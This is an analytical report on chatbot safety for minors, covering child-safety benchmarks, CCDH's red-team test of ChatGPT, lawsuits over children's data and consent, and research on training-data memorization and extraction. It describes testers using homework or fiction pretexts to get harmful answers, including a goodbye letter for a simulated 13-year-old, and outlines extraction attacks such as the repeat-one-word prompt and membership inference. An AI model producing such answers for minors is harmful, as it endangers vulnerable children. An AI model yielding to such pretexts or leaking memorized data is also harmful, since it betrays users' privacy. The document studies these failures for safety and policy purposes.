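To study how chatbots reply to minors, researchers have mostly built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test messages with a method for scoring the replies. An early one, *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025), covers ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. Its 200 prompts come from existing collections of messages that researchers use to provoke bad behaviour. People rated the replies of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models. *SproutBench* (2025) reports that the failure rates on this test were 30% to 40%. It also introduces a larger benchmark of 1,283 prompts, which covers dangers that tests designed around adults tend to overlook, such as grooming, relying too much on AI and copying dangerous pranks.

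MinorBench, another 2025 benchmark, drew partly on real conversations. Its designers studied how pupils used and misused a chatbot at a middle school, listed the risks, and wrote test prompts by hand. They learned what to test for from the pupils' behaviour, without needing to train a model on the pupils' messages.

Newer benchmarks rely more on language models. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduced KID-Bench for ages 7 to 11. It includes single questions in ten categories and longer conversations with a simulated child. A language model scores each reply from 1 to 5 using criteria from developmental psychology. In the longer conversations, reply quality fell by as much as 0.959 points. Safety also varied between languages and countries.

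*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 openly available models on AI-generated scenarios about Chinese teenagers, which the researchers had reviewed. A language model judged the replies, and even the leading models gave some that were bad enough to get negative scores. The researchers deliberately used no real teenagers' conversations, and they warn that a good score doesn't show that a model is suitable for teenagers to use unsupervised.

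That warning applies to most of this work. If one model writes the child's lines, a second replies and a third scores the replies, no child is involved. The models may also share the same mistaken idea of how children write. A developer could then raise the chatbot's score by fitting it to that idea, without making it safer for real children.

Arif and colleagues used KID-Bench to compare models' replies to questions that gave no sign of a child with their replies to questions that hinted at one. The hints raised the models' scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and giving the child's age raised them by another 9.9% to 30.4%. The models could already give more suitable replies when a message indicated that the user was a child. Some of the danger to minors therefore comes from models not having the user's age, and a company can reduce that danger by sending the age with the message. Training on real conversations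 might still help models pick up on hints when a child has given a false age.

### The Safety Not Found test

The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year, tested ChatGPT and published the results in November 2026 as *Safety Not Found*. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the researchers set up four free accounts, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada. They gave the user's age as 13 on each account and linked it to a parent's account at least a day before testing.

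From 13 to 16 October, the researchers asked the same 30 questions from each account, starting a new conversation for each question. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. Some of these answers also included details of crisis services.

The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 answers they had judged safe, often claiming that the question was for homework, research or fiction. They got harmful answers in another 49 cases, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. OpenAI paused the Irish account during this stage, and the researchers counted their unfinished attempts there as safe. The harmful answers included a goodbye letter written for a simulated 13-year-old, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in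 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which draws on CCDH's own announcement.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it was looking into the results and complained that testers don't use the same method on every company's chatbot. That may be a fair objection to comparisons between companies, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT wrote the letter.

The individual failures are serious, but 41% doesn't estimate how often ordinary teenagers get harmful answers, because the researchers chose dangerous topics. The 120 answers also came from only 30 questions, each asked four times, so a few unusual questions could shift the percentages considerably. CCDH's own staff decided what counted as harmful. The group also has a stake in the dispute, since it says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI endangered children and misled parents.

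Similar tests have found problems. In CCDH's 2025 test, researchers judged more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The fall from over half to 41% doesn't necessarily mean ChatGPT improved, because the two tests were set up differently. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the teen version launched. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some got worse after the launch. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, called the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

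These researchers found failures by pretending to be teenagers, without training a model on teenagers' conversations. A company can do the same before release. But the tests don't show what would fix the failures. OpenAI might need real teenagers' messages, better examples written by adults, or only stricter rules about what ChatGPT may say to a 13-year-old who claims a question is for homework.

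The parental alerts illustrate this uncertainty. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian accounts never received one. OpenAI's software scans for signs of danger, and trained reviewers then decide whether to contact a parent. All four accounts had sent the same questions, so the software could evidently detect the danger in at least some of them. The difference may have come from the reviewers or from how OpenAI runs the system in each country, and more training data wouldn't fix either.

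None of the four parent accounts received an alert about eating disorders, although the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful. The software may have missed the signs, in which case better data could help. But testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute did receive one such alert, on a paid account. They reported that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history, while users of new accounts could discuss suicide or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering one. If so, the system may alert parents only after a pattern builds up, which would be a choice about timing rather than a failure to understand teenagers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the institute's findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

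Companies may not be using the evidence they already have of harmful answers to children. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin in September 2025, got harmful answers from ChatGPT, and reported them through OpenAI's form. OpenAI may have acted on the reports it didn't answer. If it didn't act on them, a shortage of examples was probably not the main obstacle to making ChatGPT safer for children.

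Before that test, the researchers switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on a user's chats, because they didn't want the harmful answers to end up in a future model. Using raw conversations to teach a chatbot how to reply carries the same risk. If a 13-year-old got a dangerous answer, a model that learns to reproduce the whole exchange learns that answer too. Somebody has to find the bad replies and write better ones, and that person will usually be an adult.

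### Can invented conversations replace real ones?

Researchers have compared real and artificial dialogue with children, mainly to study language rather than safety. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2024) tested how well language models imitate conversations between young children and their caregivers. The models came close to real speech in their words and sentences. But they were worse at reproducing how a conversation develops, made the speakers echo each other too much, and produced less variety than real families.

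This result is worrying for safety work because a child may reveal a problem in how she changes the subject. Training a chatbot with a simulated 12-year-old who answers every question helpfully would prepare it poorly to talk to real ones. However, the study looked at much younger children, and teenagers' typing may be easier to imitate because models have been trained on a lot of it from the public internet.

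In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained small models on 29 million words of real English conversation with young children, on a similar amount of synthetic dialogue, or on other kinds of text for comparison. They tested the models on grammar and meaning, and concluded that the real conversations were not uniquely valuable. Synthetic dialogue can therefore be good enough to teach a model language even if it doesn't sound quite like a real family, but it might still be too tidy to teach a classifier to recognize distress.

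### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether minors' real conversations make a chatbot safer for minors than the alternatives would. An experiment could test this by starting with one model and making several versions that differ only in their extra training data:

- a version with no extra training
- a version with no extra training that receives the user's age with each message
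- a version trained on 10,000 conversations that minors contributed with permission
- a version trained on 10,000 conversations that teachers, nurses and psychologists wrote
- a version trained on 10,000 conversations that a language model wrote

The three trained versions would need the same training method and equally good replies. Otherwise the psychologists' version might do best because its replies were better, not because the psychologists had imitated children well. One group of specialists could write the replies for all three, so that only the children's side of the conversation differed. The researchers could also give the trained versions the user's age in half the tests, since the age alone might account for much of the improvement.

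All five versions would then answer messages from a separate group of minors who had also given permission. The test has to use real messages, because messages written by a language model would give an unfair advantage to the version trained on a language model's conversations. So even a company that hopes to train entirely on invented conversations needs some real ones to find out whether that training works. No child would have to see the replies, because the researchers could run the test on stored messages.

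Judges who didn't know which version wrote a reply would record whether it misunderstood the child, missed a danger, raised a false alarm or contained something harmful. An average score could hide a bad tradeoff, such as a version that detects more eating disorders but sends parents five times as many false warnings. The researchers would need separate results for each age group and language, and for long conversations as well as single messages.

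The test would also have to be much larger than CCDH's. If one version gave harmful answers to 41% of high-risk questions and another to 35%, researchers would need roughly 1,000 different questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer by giving every version the same questions and comparing their answers to each one.

If the version trained on real conversations were clearly safer, that would strengthen the case for letting companies use minors' conversations. It wouldn't justify using them without permission, because the conversations in the experiment came from volunteers. A company could reply that volunteers rarely include the most distressed teenagers, so it needs everyone's conversations to include theirs. The researchers could check this by testing how each version handles messages from teenagers in treatment for eating disorders or self-harm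 who had agreed to take part. If the specialists' version did just as well, a ban on training with minors' conversations would do minors little harm.

The researchers should also repeat the training with 1,000 and 100,000 real conversations. If the results were no better with 100,000 than with 10,000, a company could get the benefit from a few thousand paid volunteers and would have no safety reason to collect millions of conversations by default.

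## Whether a parent or a teenager can validly consent

Recruiting volunteers, or asking parents under position two, solves little unless the consent is valid. Lawyers and medical ethicists usually look for four conditions. The person must be able to understand the decision and reason about it (capacity), have the relevant facts (information), be able to say no without losing something they need (freedom to refuse), and be able to change their mind later (withdrawal). A 9-year-old, a 16-year-old and a parent fall short on different conditions.

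### Capacity, information, refusal and withdrawal

In 1982, the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell tested the capacity to consent by giving hypothetical medical decisions to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. The 14-year-olds generally understood and reasoned about as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds did worse, although they often chose the same sensible option. Grace Icenogle and colleagues later tested more than 5,000 people in 11 countries, and reported in 2019 that people's ability to reason when calm reaches adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint keeps developing into adulthood.

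Neither study was about data, and the effects of a medicine are easier to picture than the effects of training. But they suggest that a 16-year-old can decide about a training setting if a company asks her clearly when she is calm. The setting also applies to what she types at midnight after a break-up, when she may use much less judgment. A 9-year-old can object, and adults should listen if he doesn't want the computer to learn from his stories. He can't weigh what might happen to them in ten years, but his parent can do so about as well as any adult.

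Minors and their parents have little information about what they would be consenting to, and even some adult users complain that they didn't understand the arrangement. Two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI does disclose that contractors may open chats, so the dispute may depend on how clearly it told people. Unlike the child, a parent hasn't read the conversations, and if she consents when the account is opened, they haven't been written yet.

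A company can also find new uses for old chats. Kentucky's attorney general accuses the company behind Character.AI of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model, according to *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. If that is true, users who signed up before the change couldn't have known what they were agreeing to.

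Whether someone can freely refuse depends on how the company asks. A 9-year-old tends to go along with whatever a parent or teacher has set up. A 16-year-old may need the chatbot for school, and on a linked ChatGPT account she can't change the training setting. A parent can refuse more freely, unless the company requires consent to training as a condition of using the service, which COPPA allows when it trains its own model.

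In all three cases, consent is hard to withdraw fully, because a company can't easily undo training. The 9-year-old would also have to wait years before he could make the choice himself.

A 16-year-old can come close to giving valid consent if the company asks well, but a 9-year-old can't. Strictly speaking, a parent can't consent for either of them. Medical ethicists prefer the term "parental permission" because people can consent only for themselves.

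### Doe v. OpenAI

A lawsuit may test whether a minor's agreement is legally valid. On 13 October 2026, a Hawaii mother sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son (*Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, No. 3:26-cv-11781). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) quotes extensively from the complaint. The complaint's claims about what OpenAI did are allegations.

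According to the complaint, children can open an account by entering their names, stating that they are at least 13 and clicking "Continue", and OpenAI doesn't contact their parents. The girl first asked about dinner and homework, Maxwell reports in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data* (2026). Later, worried about acne, she sent selfies, and she asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her brother asked for relationship advice and uploaded photos of himself and his surroundings. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory, follow-up questions and mirroring of users' style led children to reveal more and more, and that OpenAI trained models on children's data and built a profile of each child. If the account of the girl's chats is accurate, a parent who had agreed in February to training would probably have pictured homework questions.

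Families can't sue under COPPA, which leaves enforcement to the FTC and the states, so the mother relies on California law. California lets minors make most contracts and cancel them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Under Section 6701 of the state's Family Code, however, minors can't "give a delegation of power" or make a contract about personal property that isn't in their "immediate possession or control". The complaint argues that ChatGPT's terms fall under this section, which would make them void from the start.

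It matters whether the terms are void or are only terms that a minor can cancel, because if they are void, so is the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, and the family can stay in court. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook*, minors used section 6701 to challenge Facebook's use of their names and pictures alongside adverts. A federal judge in San Francisco rejected the argument in 2014, and an appeals court upheld the result the next year, noting that the minors had kept using Facebook after they sued. The new complaint describes itself as the first to ask California courts to apply these laws to an AI company. It calls the application "straightforward", but the Facebook case suggests otherwise.

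To win on the property argument, the family probably has to show that a child's words and photos count as personal property and that she doesn't control them when she accepts the terms. Lack of control is harder to argue for photos on her own phone. But most of the conversations don't exist yet when she accepts, and they are later stored on OpenAI's servers. The delegation argument looks weaker, since delegating a power usually means appointing someone to act for you.

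OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, as Arntz notes in *OpenAI sued over children safety and data use* (2026). Under section 1568.5 of California's Civil Code, a minor's statement that a parent has agreed "shall not be considered to be consent". This seems to be the stronger part of the case. The section doesn't itself require a parent's agreement, and minors can make many contracts without one. But OpenAI chose to require permission and, if the complaint is right, didn't try to find out whether a parent had given it.

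The family's lawyers want to represent everyone in the United States who accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then sent OpenAI at least one token (a word or part of a word), from November 2022 onward. Because the lawyers read section 6701 as a strict rule, they include minors who typed a false age. That reading would help the 12-year-old with the volcano worksheet, whose false birth year defeats most other protections. But it would also apply the same rule to a 17-year-old and a 9-year-old, and it might void a teenager's agreement with an email provider, so a judge could be reluctant to adopt it.

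The family asks the court to declare the terms void and to award restitution, punitive damages and "an equity stake in OpenAI, or the cash value thereof". The complaint compares OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and owes the value of the wine. Each child's share would depend on how many tokens she contributed, which is an odd measure, since a child who pasted in a textbook chapter would get far more than one who wrote a sentence about not eating. If a court decided that 1% of a company worth $1 trillion came from minors' chats, and 10 million people qualified, they would get $1,000 each on average. But the 1% and the 10 million are invented, and nobody has a good way of working out how much of OpenAI's value comes from those chats. OpenAI could also ask the court to subtract the value of the service the children received.

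Arntz reports that OpenAI calls the lawsuit "misguided" and points to its protections for younger users. According to Maxwell, the company has also argued that lawsuits against its products could push teenagers towards AI services with fewer protections. That may be true, but it doesn't address the claim about consent. As of 14 October, the day after the family sued, OpenAI had not filed an answer and no court had ruled on the allegations.

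### What the states allege about children's data

Also on 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety. They also allege that it collects and uses children's data without proper consent, and doesn't take appropriate steps to find out which users are children. Montana brings a claim under state privacy law. Nebraska relies partly on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act (Carolino, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, 2026).

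Florida sued in June and made similar claims about data. It alleges that OpenAI had no way to notify the parents of under-13s or get their consent, and that parents couldn't see what their children had shared, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that one count treats the alleged COPPA violation as an unfair practice under Florida law, and that the state stresses it isn't enforcing COPPA directly.

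A weakness in Florida's COPPA argument is that it appears to infer the "actual knowledge" the law requires from the lack of age verification in the free version. A company that doesn't check ages may well suspect that children use its service without knowing that a particular user is 10. The *Doe* complaint is more useful on this point because it alleges that a child under 13 told ChatGPT her age and could still go on using it.

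The states' demands differ from the Hawaii family's. Florida asks the court to stop OpenAI from processing minors' data without notice, parental consent and a way to opt out, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the other eight want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) adds that they seek deletion of user data.

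According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers. The states could win without settling who can consent, because a court could find that OpenAI misled parents whether or not a 16-year-old can make that decision.

### When the parent is the problem

OpenAI could fix many of the problems alleged in these lawsuits by verifying parents' permission and asking about training separately. These changes wouldn't help a 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot because his father hits him, or because he is gay and thinks his parents would throw him out.

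If a boy has accused his father of something in a conversation, the company can't describe that conversation to the father without betraying the boy. If it says nothing, the father authorises the use of an accusation against himself without knowing that it exists. The company could avoid alerting the father by asking about training in general before the boy has written anything, but the most important conversations would then be the ones the father knows least about when he decides.

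To protect children under 13, COPPA lets parents review what a company has collected from them. This creates a further risk, because a father could use that right to read what his 12-year-old daughter wrote about him.

Parents and teenagers can also disagree in less dangerous ways. A mother might refuse because she worries about what her daughter has written about the divorce, even though the daughter would be happy to contribute. A father might agree to training in return for a cheaper subscription.

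Some laws let young people seek help without a parent's consent. California allows minors aged 12 and over to consent to outpatient counselling if they are mature enough. The GDPR's preamble says that a parent's consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. These exceptions are meant to get help to young people, and training on their conversations gives them none. The exceptions therefore support letting young people talk to a chatbot in private much more than letting the company train on what they wrote.

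### Siblings, friends and classmates

A parent and a teenager can't consent for other people who appear in the conversation, such as the classmate Callum hit. COPPA protects information a company collects from a child online, so it gives the classmate's parents no right to review or delete what Callum's sister typed about their son. Photos of a teenager's surroundings, like those in *Doe*, may show other children too.

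A family that refuses to let its child's chats be used for training can't stop other children from mentioning that child in theirs. Suppose a class has 25 pupils and only 5 families agree to training. If each of those 5 pupils mentions 4 classmates chosen at random, about 12 of the other 20 pupils will appear in the training data without their families' consent.

Adults also write about other people, and requiring everyone's consent would stop nearly all training on conversations. Companies will say this makes the objection unreasonable, but they still have to protect third parties. Since consent can't do that, they need another way, and deleting names may not be enough. Children may deserve more care here than adults, since a 12-year-old is less likely to think about whether her brother would mind.

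### Which promises training can keep

One way to handle disagreements between parent and child is to require both the parent's permission and the teenager's assent, as medical research usually does. A company can easily do this by leaving out any conversation unless both have agreed. A father could then no longer contribute his daughter's chats against her will, as a linked ChatGPT account now allows. The company can also respect a 9-year-old's refusal, even though agreement from a child that young means little.

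The company also has to keep the boy's refusal from his violent father, who might ask why he had switched training off. OpenAI already notifies parents when a teenager unlinks an account, but it would have to keep changes to the training setting private. If the boy wanted to contribute his conversations, he would still need permission from the father he fears. The HHS rules allow an ethics board to waive that permission for a safety study, but for ordinary training the company can leave his conversations out.

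Companies can also ask about each use separately and attach the answers to each conversation. A family might let its conversations train a safety classifier but not a general model. The company would then have to restrict the classifier's scores as well, because developers can use them to train the general model. A long list of questions would tire parents, so two questions, one about safety work and one about general models, might be the practical limit.

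A right to withdraw at 18 addresses the objection that a parent's choice shouldn't bind a child who has become an adult. US guidance on medical research generally expects researchers to seek consent from participants who reach adulthood during a study. The GDPR's preamble supports letting adults erase data they agreed to share as children. When a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's turns 18, ChatGPT gives her control of her settings but leaves the earlier choices in place. OpenAI could instead ask her again whether it may train on her chats, including earlier ones, and use them only if she agrees.

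| What someone asks for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out future chats | Yes | Yes, for later models |
| Withdraw one conversation | Yes, if the company can find it | Only from stored copies and later training |
| Use it only for a safety classifier | Yes, if the limit also covers the classifier's scores | Not if a general model has already learned from either |
| Remove a friend's details | Partly, because software misses some | Only from stored copies, again partly |
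| Reverse a parent's choice at 18 | Yes, if the company has waited | Only for later models |

A company could keep more of these promises by waiting to train on a conversation until the user had turned 18 and agreed. It would need to store a 17-year-old's chats for only a few months. A 9-year-old's chats would have to be stored for nine years, during which someone might steal them, and COPPA's limit on retention would probably forbid keeping them that long. A shorter delay of perhaps 90 days would at least give families time to reconsider before any training.

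To honor a withdrawal of consent, a company also has to know whose conversation it has. Disconnecting a chat from a teenager's account makes it harder for a contractor who reads the chat to identify her, but Google may then be unable to find the chat if she asks to withdraw it when she turns 18. Google could keep a coded link between the chat and the account in a separate database with restricted access, but this would give up some of the privacy gained by disconnecting them.

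## What a trained model retains, and how far differential privacy limits it

A trained model will probably reveal nothing recognisable from most conversations, because one chat among millions changes the weights only slightly. But models do store some passages closely enough to repeat them. A family deciding whether to consent to training can't know in advance whether its own chats will be stored this way, and a company can only estimate the risk.

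### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a passage if it has stored enough information to reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage, usually by finding a prompt that the model continues with that text. A model can therefore have memorized a passage that nobody has extracted.

To measure memorization, researchers often take a passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens (a little under 40 words), and let it produce the next 50, choosing the most probable token each time. If all 50 match the original, they count the passage as memorized.

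This test can overstate what a stranger could extract, because a stranger wouldn't know the first 50 tokens of a child's chat. It can also miss short disclosures. The 12-year-old's whole message about her brother and the volcano worksheet is only about 35 tokens long, so if a model continued "my brother callum" with "hit a kid at school", the test wouldn't count it.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract training text from a model without access to the training data. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for passages the model gave unusually high probability. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages, some rare and sensitive. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, partly by asking it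 to repeat one word forever until it began producing other text. The extracted text in both studies included contact details.

Companies have since made their chatbots harder to attack this way, but the models may still retain the text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that chatbots tend not to emit training data under the standard tests, but that further fine-tuning can make them do so. In one experiment, a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had learned before the fine-tuning. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) concludes more generally that failing to recover information directly doesn't show that a model has lost it.

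The longest extractions come from books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim passages of the first Harry Potter novel extracted from four commercial models. The longest passage from each model ranged from 821 words for GPT-4.1 to 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results show how much a large model can store, but they are weak evidence about the risk to one family, because a bestseller probably appears in training data many times and a child's chat usually doesn't.

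### Repetition, model size and rare details

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to each next word in its training data. When many examples share a pattern, the model can predict them better by learning the pattern, which also helps it predict new text. A phone number follows no pattern, so the model can get better at predicting it only by storing it.

Repetition raises the risk of memorization because each appearance adjusts the weights in the same direction. For long passages, repetition may be necessary. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, review evidence that models need substantial repetition to memorize text word for word. Many apparent cases of memorization after a single appearance turn out to be templates or common phrases that the model could piece together. This is fairly reassuring for a message that a child sent once,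 but less so for a home address that she pastes into forty chats.

Larger models can store more, and early studies found that they memorized more. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for fine-tuning that changes a model's weights. But size may matter less than how long training lasts. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent effect of size when training stopped at the point where the model did best on examples it hadn't trained on, but larger models memorized more when training continued past that point.

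Their most worrying result concerns rare details. They built a training set of 2,000 invented job applications, in which a small share of the examples asked for the applicant's "favorite number", a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application, so a model could only memorize it. When 20 of the 2,000 examples (1%) asked for this number, the model memorized them far more strongly than when it trained on those 20 alone.

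The ordinary applications, which made up the other 99%, caused this. Developers usually stop training when a model no longer improves on fresh examples. The ordinary applications kept the average result improving, so training continued for several more passes, and each pass showed the model the 20 secrets again. A company that trained on thousands of homework chats and a handful of disclosures about family violence could get a good average result while its model memorized the disclosures.

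### Measurements on conversations

The most relevant figures come from WildChat, a collection of one million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had agreed to share them, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned small open models on a million WildChat passages of 128 tokens each, using each passage once.

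Pythia, a model with 1.4 billion weights, memorized 4.09% of the passages by the 50-token test. After the same training on ordinary web pages, it memorized 0.015%. At the first rate, it would memorize about 41,000 of a million passages from minors' chats.

That figure is less alarming than it looks, because people often paste the same prompts into chatbots. Borkar and colleagues attribute memorization in chats and emails largely to duplicated and templated text. For most groups of WildChat passages they compared, the short phrases in a typical memorized passage appeared about 5,000 times elsewhere in the training data, compared with about 100 times for those in similar passages the model hadn't memorized. Many of the 41,000 would therefore be stock prompts and standard replies, and the test doesn't show how many would contain anything private.

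The memorization rate also rose with model size. Across five versions of the model Qwen, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, a tenfold increase in size multiplied memorization of WildChat by about 2.5. That estimate is rough because it is based on only five sizes, and commercial chatbots are probably much larger than any of them.

Before training, a company can remove some of the passages a model is likely to memorize. Borkar and colleagues built a classifier to predict these passages and removed the 10% of WildChat that it ranked as most at risk. Memorization in a version of Qwen fell from 4.87% to 2.90%, while removing a random 10% lowered it only to 4.54%. The same method eliminated memorization of web pages. Memorization was hardest to predict for conversations, and even the 20% of WildChat ranked as most at risk contained only 56% of what the model later memorized.

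These experiments trained models to predict everything in a conversation. Companies often fine-tune chatbots to predict only the reply instead, with the user's message as context. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) examines this method. Researchers at OpenAI planted invented emails in the training data, each with a secret four-digit code, and later checked whether the model could supply the code.

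When the code appeared in both the user's message and the reply, the model barely memorized it, even after many repetitions, because it could copy the code from the message. When the researchers redacted the code in the message but left it in the reply, the model could no longer copy it, and often memorized it after a few repetitions.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that a secret's risk depends on the rest of the data. In one run that included some codes repeated up to 64 times, codes that appeared only twice left a clear trace in the model, and many that appeared four times could be extracted. When every code appeared just twice, the trace disappeared. Codes that came late in training also left stronger traces. A company that plants a few test secrets and fails to extract them hasn't shown that its users' secrets are safe.

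Names that appear only in the input can leak too, though the evidence is mixed. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital reports to write follow-up plans, a task that didn't require patients' names. They gave a model the text before a name and the name's first letter. A small Llama model completed names correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after. But both counts covered only 15 different names, and fine-tuning didn't consistently increase leakage in models with 8 billion weights or more. How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it.

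Word-for-word tests also miss passages that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted an open model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and compared its output with its training examples. They estimated that character-by-character matching missed at least 90% of the near copies found by comparing meaning. If a model retold the 12-year-old's story with "Connor" in place of "Callum", her classmates might still recognize it even though a word-for-word test would miss it.

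Barbero and colleagues also recovered training questions word for word from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach the model to repeat questions. Training on ratings of replies, the gentler of the two methods described at the start, may therefore still leave some of a child's words in the model. However, the recovered questions were mathematics problems, which may also appear elsewhere on the internet, and the method requires more control than commercial chatbots normally give users.

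Someone can learn something private from a model without extracting any text. Membership inference is an attack that estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by measuring how much more probable the text is under the model than under a comparison model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a version that takes little compute and concludes that fine-tuned models carry greater privacy risks than researchers had thought. This matters for the safety-only position because even a self-harm classifier, which can't write out a teenager's message, could expose something private about her. If a company trained it only on messages that reviewers had marked as dangerous, evidence that hers was among them would also be evidence that reviewers had marked it as dangerous.

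### No published test on minors' conversations

No published study appears to have measured how much a model memorizes from minors' chatbot conversations. WildChat doesn't record users' ages. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used student essays containing names, addresses and phone numbers, but the essays came from an online course, and most of its students were probably adults.

Minors' chats might carry more risk than adults' or less. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) suggests that children may share uniquely identifying details in ways adults do not, which would give a model more of the rare facts that it can learn only by memorizing them. But thousands of pupils paste in the same worksheets, so much of what a model memorized from them might be homework questions. A company with minors' chats could find out by running the tests above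 on a small model that it never releases, and it could publish separate rates for disclosures and schoolwork.

### Why removing names is not enough

Removing names, addresses and account numbers lowers the risk, and a company should do it. But *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier studies for the view that simple anonymization offers too little protection, and the girl's message shows several reasons why.

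Even if software catches "callum" in lower case, the rest of the message can still identify her. Suppose 5,000 twelve-year-old girls live in her city and half have a brother at school. If one in 50 of those 2,500 girls has a brother who has repeatedly hit other pupils, 50 remain. If one in 50 of them has a volcano worksheet due tomorrow, only one is left. These numbers are invented, and a stranger would struggle to look up such facts, but a teacher at her school would already know them.

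Incomplete removal may make memorization worse. Suppose the chatbot answered, "I'm sorry to hear about Callum," and the company's software removed the name from the girl's message but missed it in the reply. The model would then have to predict the name without having seen it in her message, and the OpenAI researchers found the strongest memorization under that condition. In 2025 Borkar and another group of colleagues reported that removing one person's details can lead a model to memorize details about someone else that it hadn't memorized before.

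A company could also delete the mentions of the brother, the fight, the crying mother and the worksheet, but that would leave little except "i cant eat", without the context a classifier needs to interpret it. Even when a message contains no identifying facts, software may be able to infer things about the writer from her style.

*Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) describes an alternative to training on raw customer service dialogues, which is to train on synthetic ones that keep only the steps of each procedure. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 raw dialogues often reproduced the customers' preferences, and a model trained on the synthetic dialogues did so less. This may work for restaurant bookings, which follow a standard procedure, but conversations about a child's distress don't follow one.

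### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any record, without anyone having to decide which details are sensitive. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. M is a training method that includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

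Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

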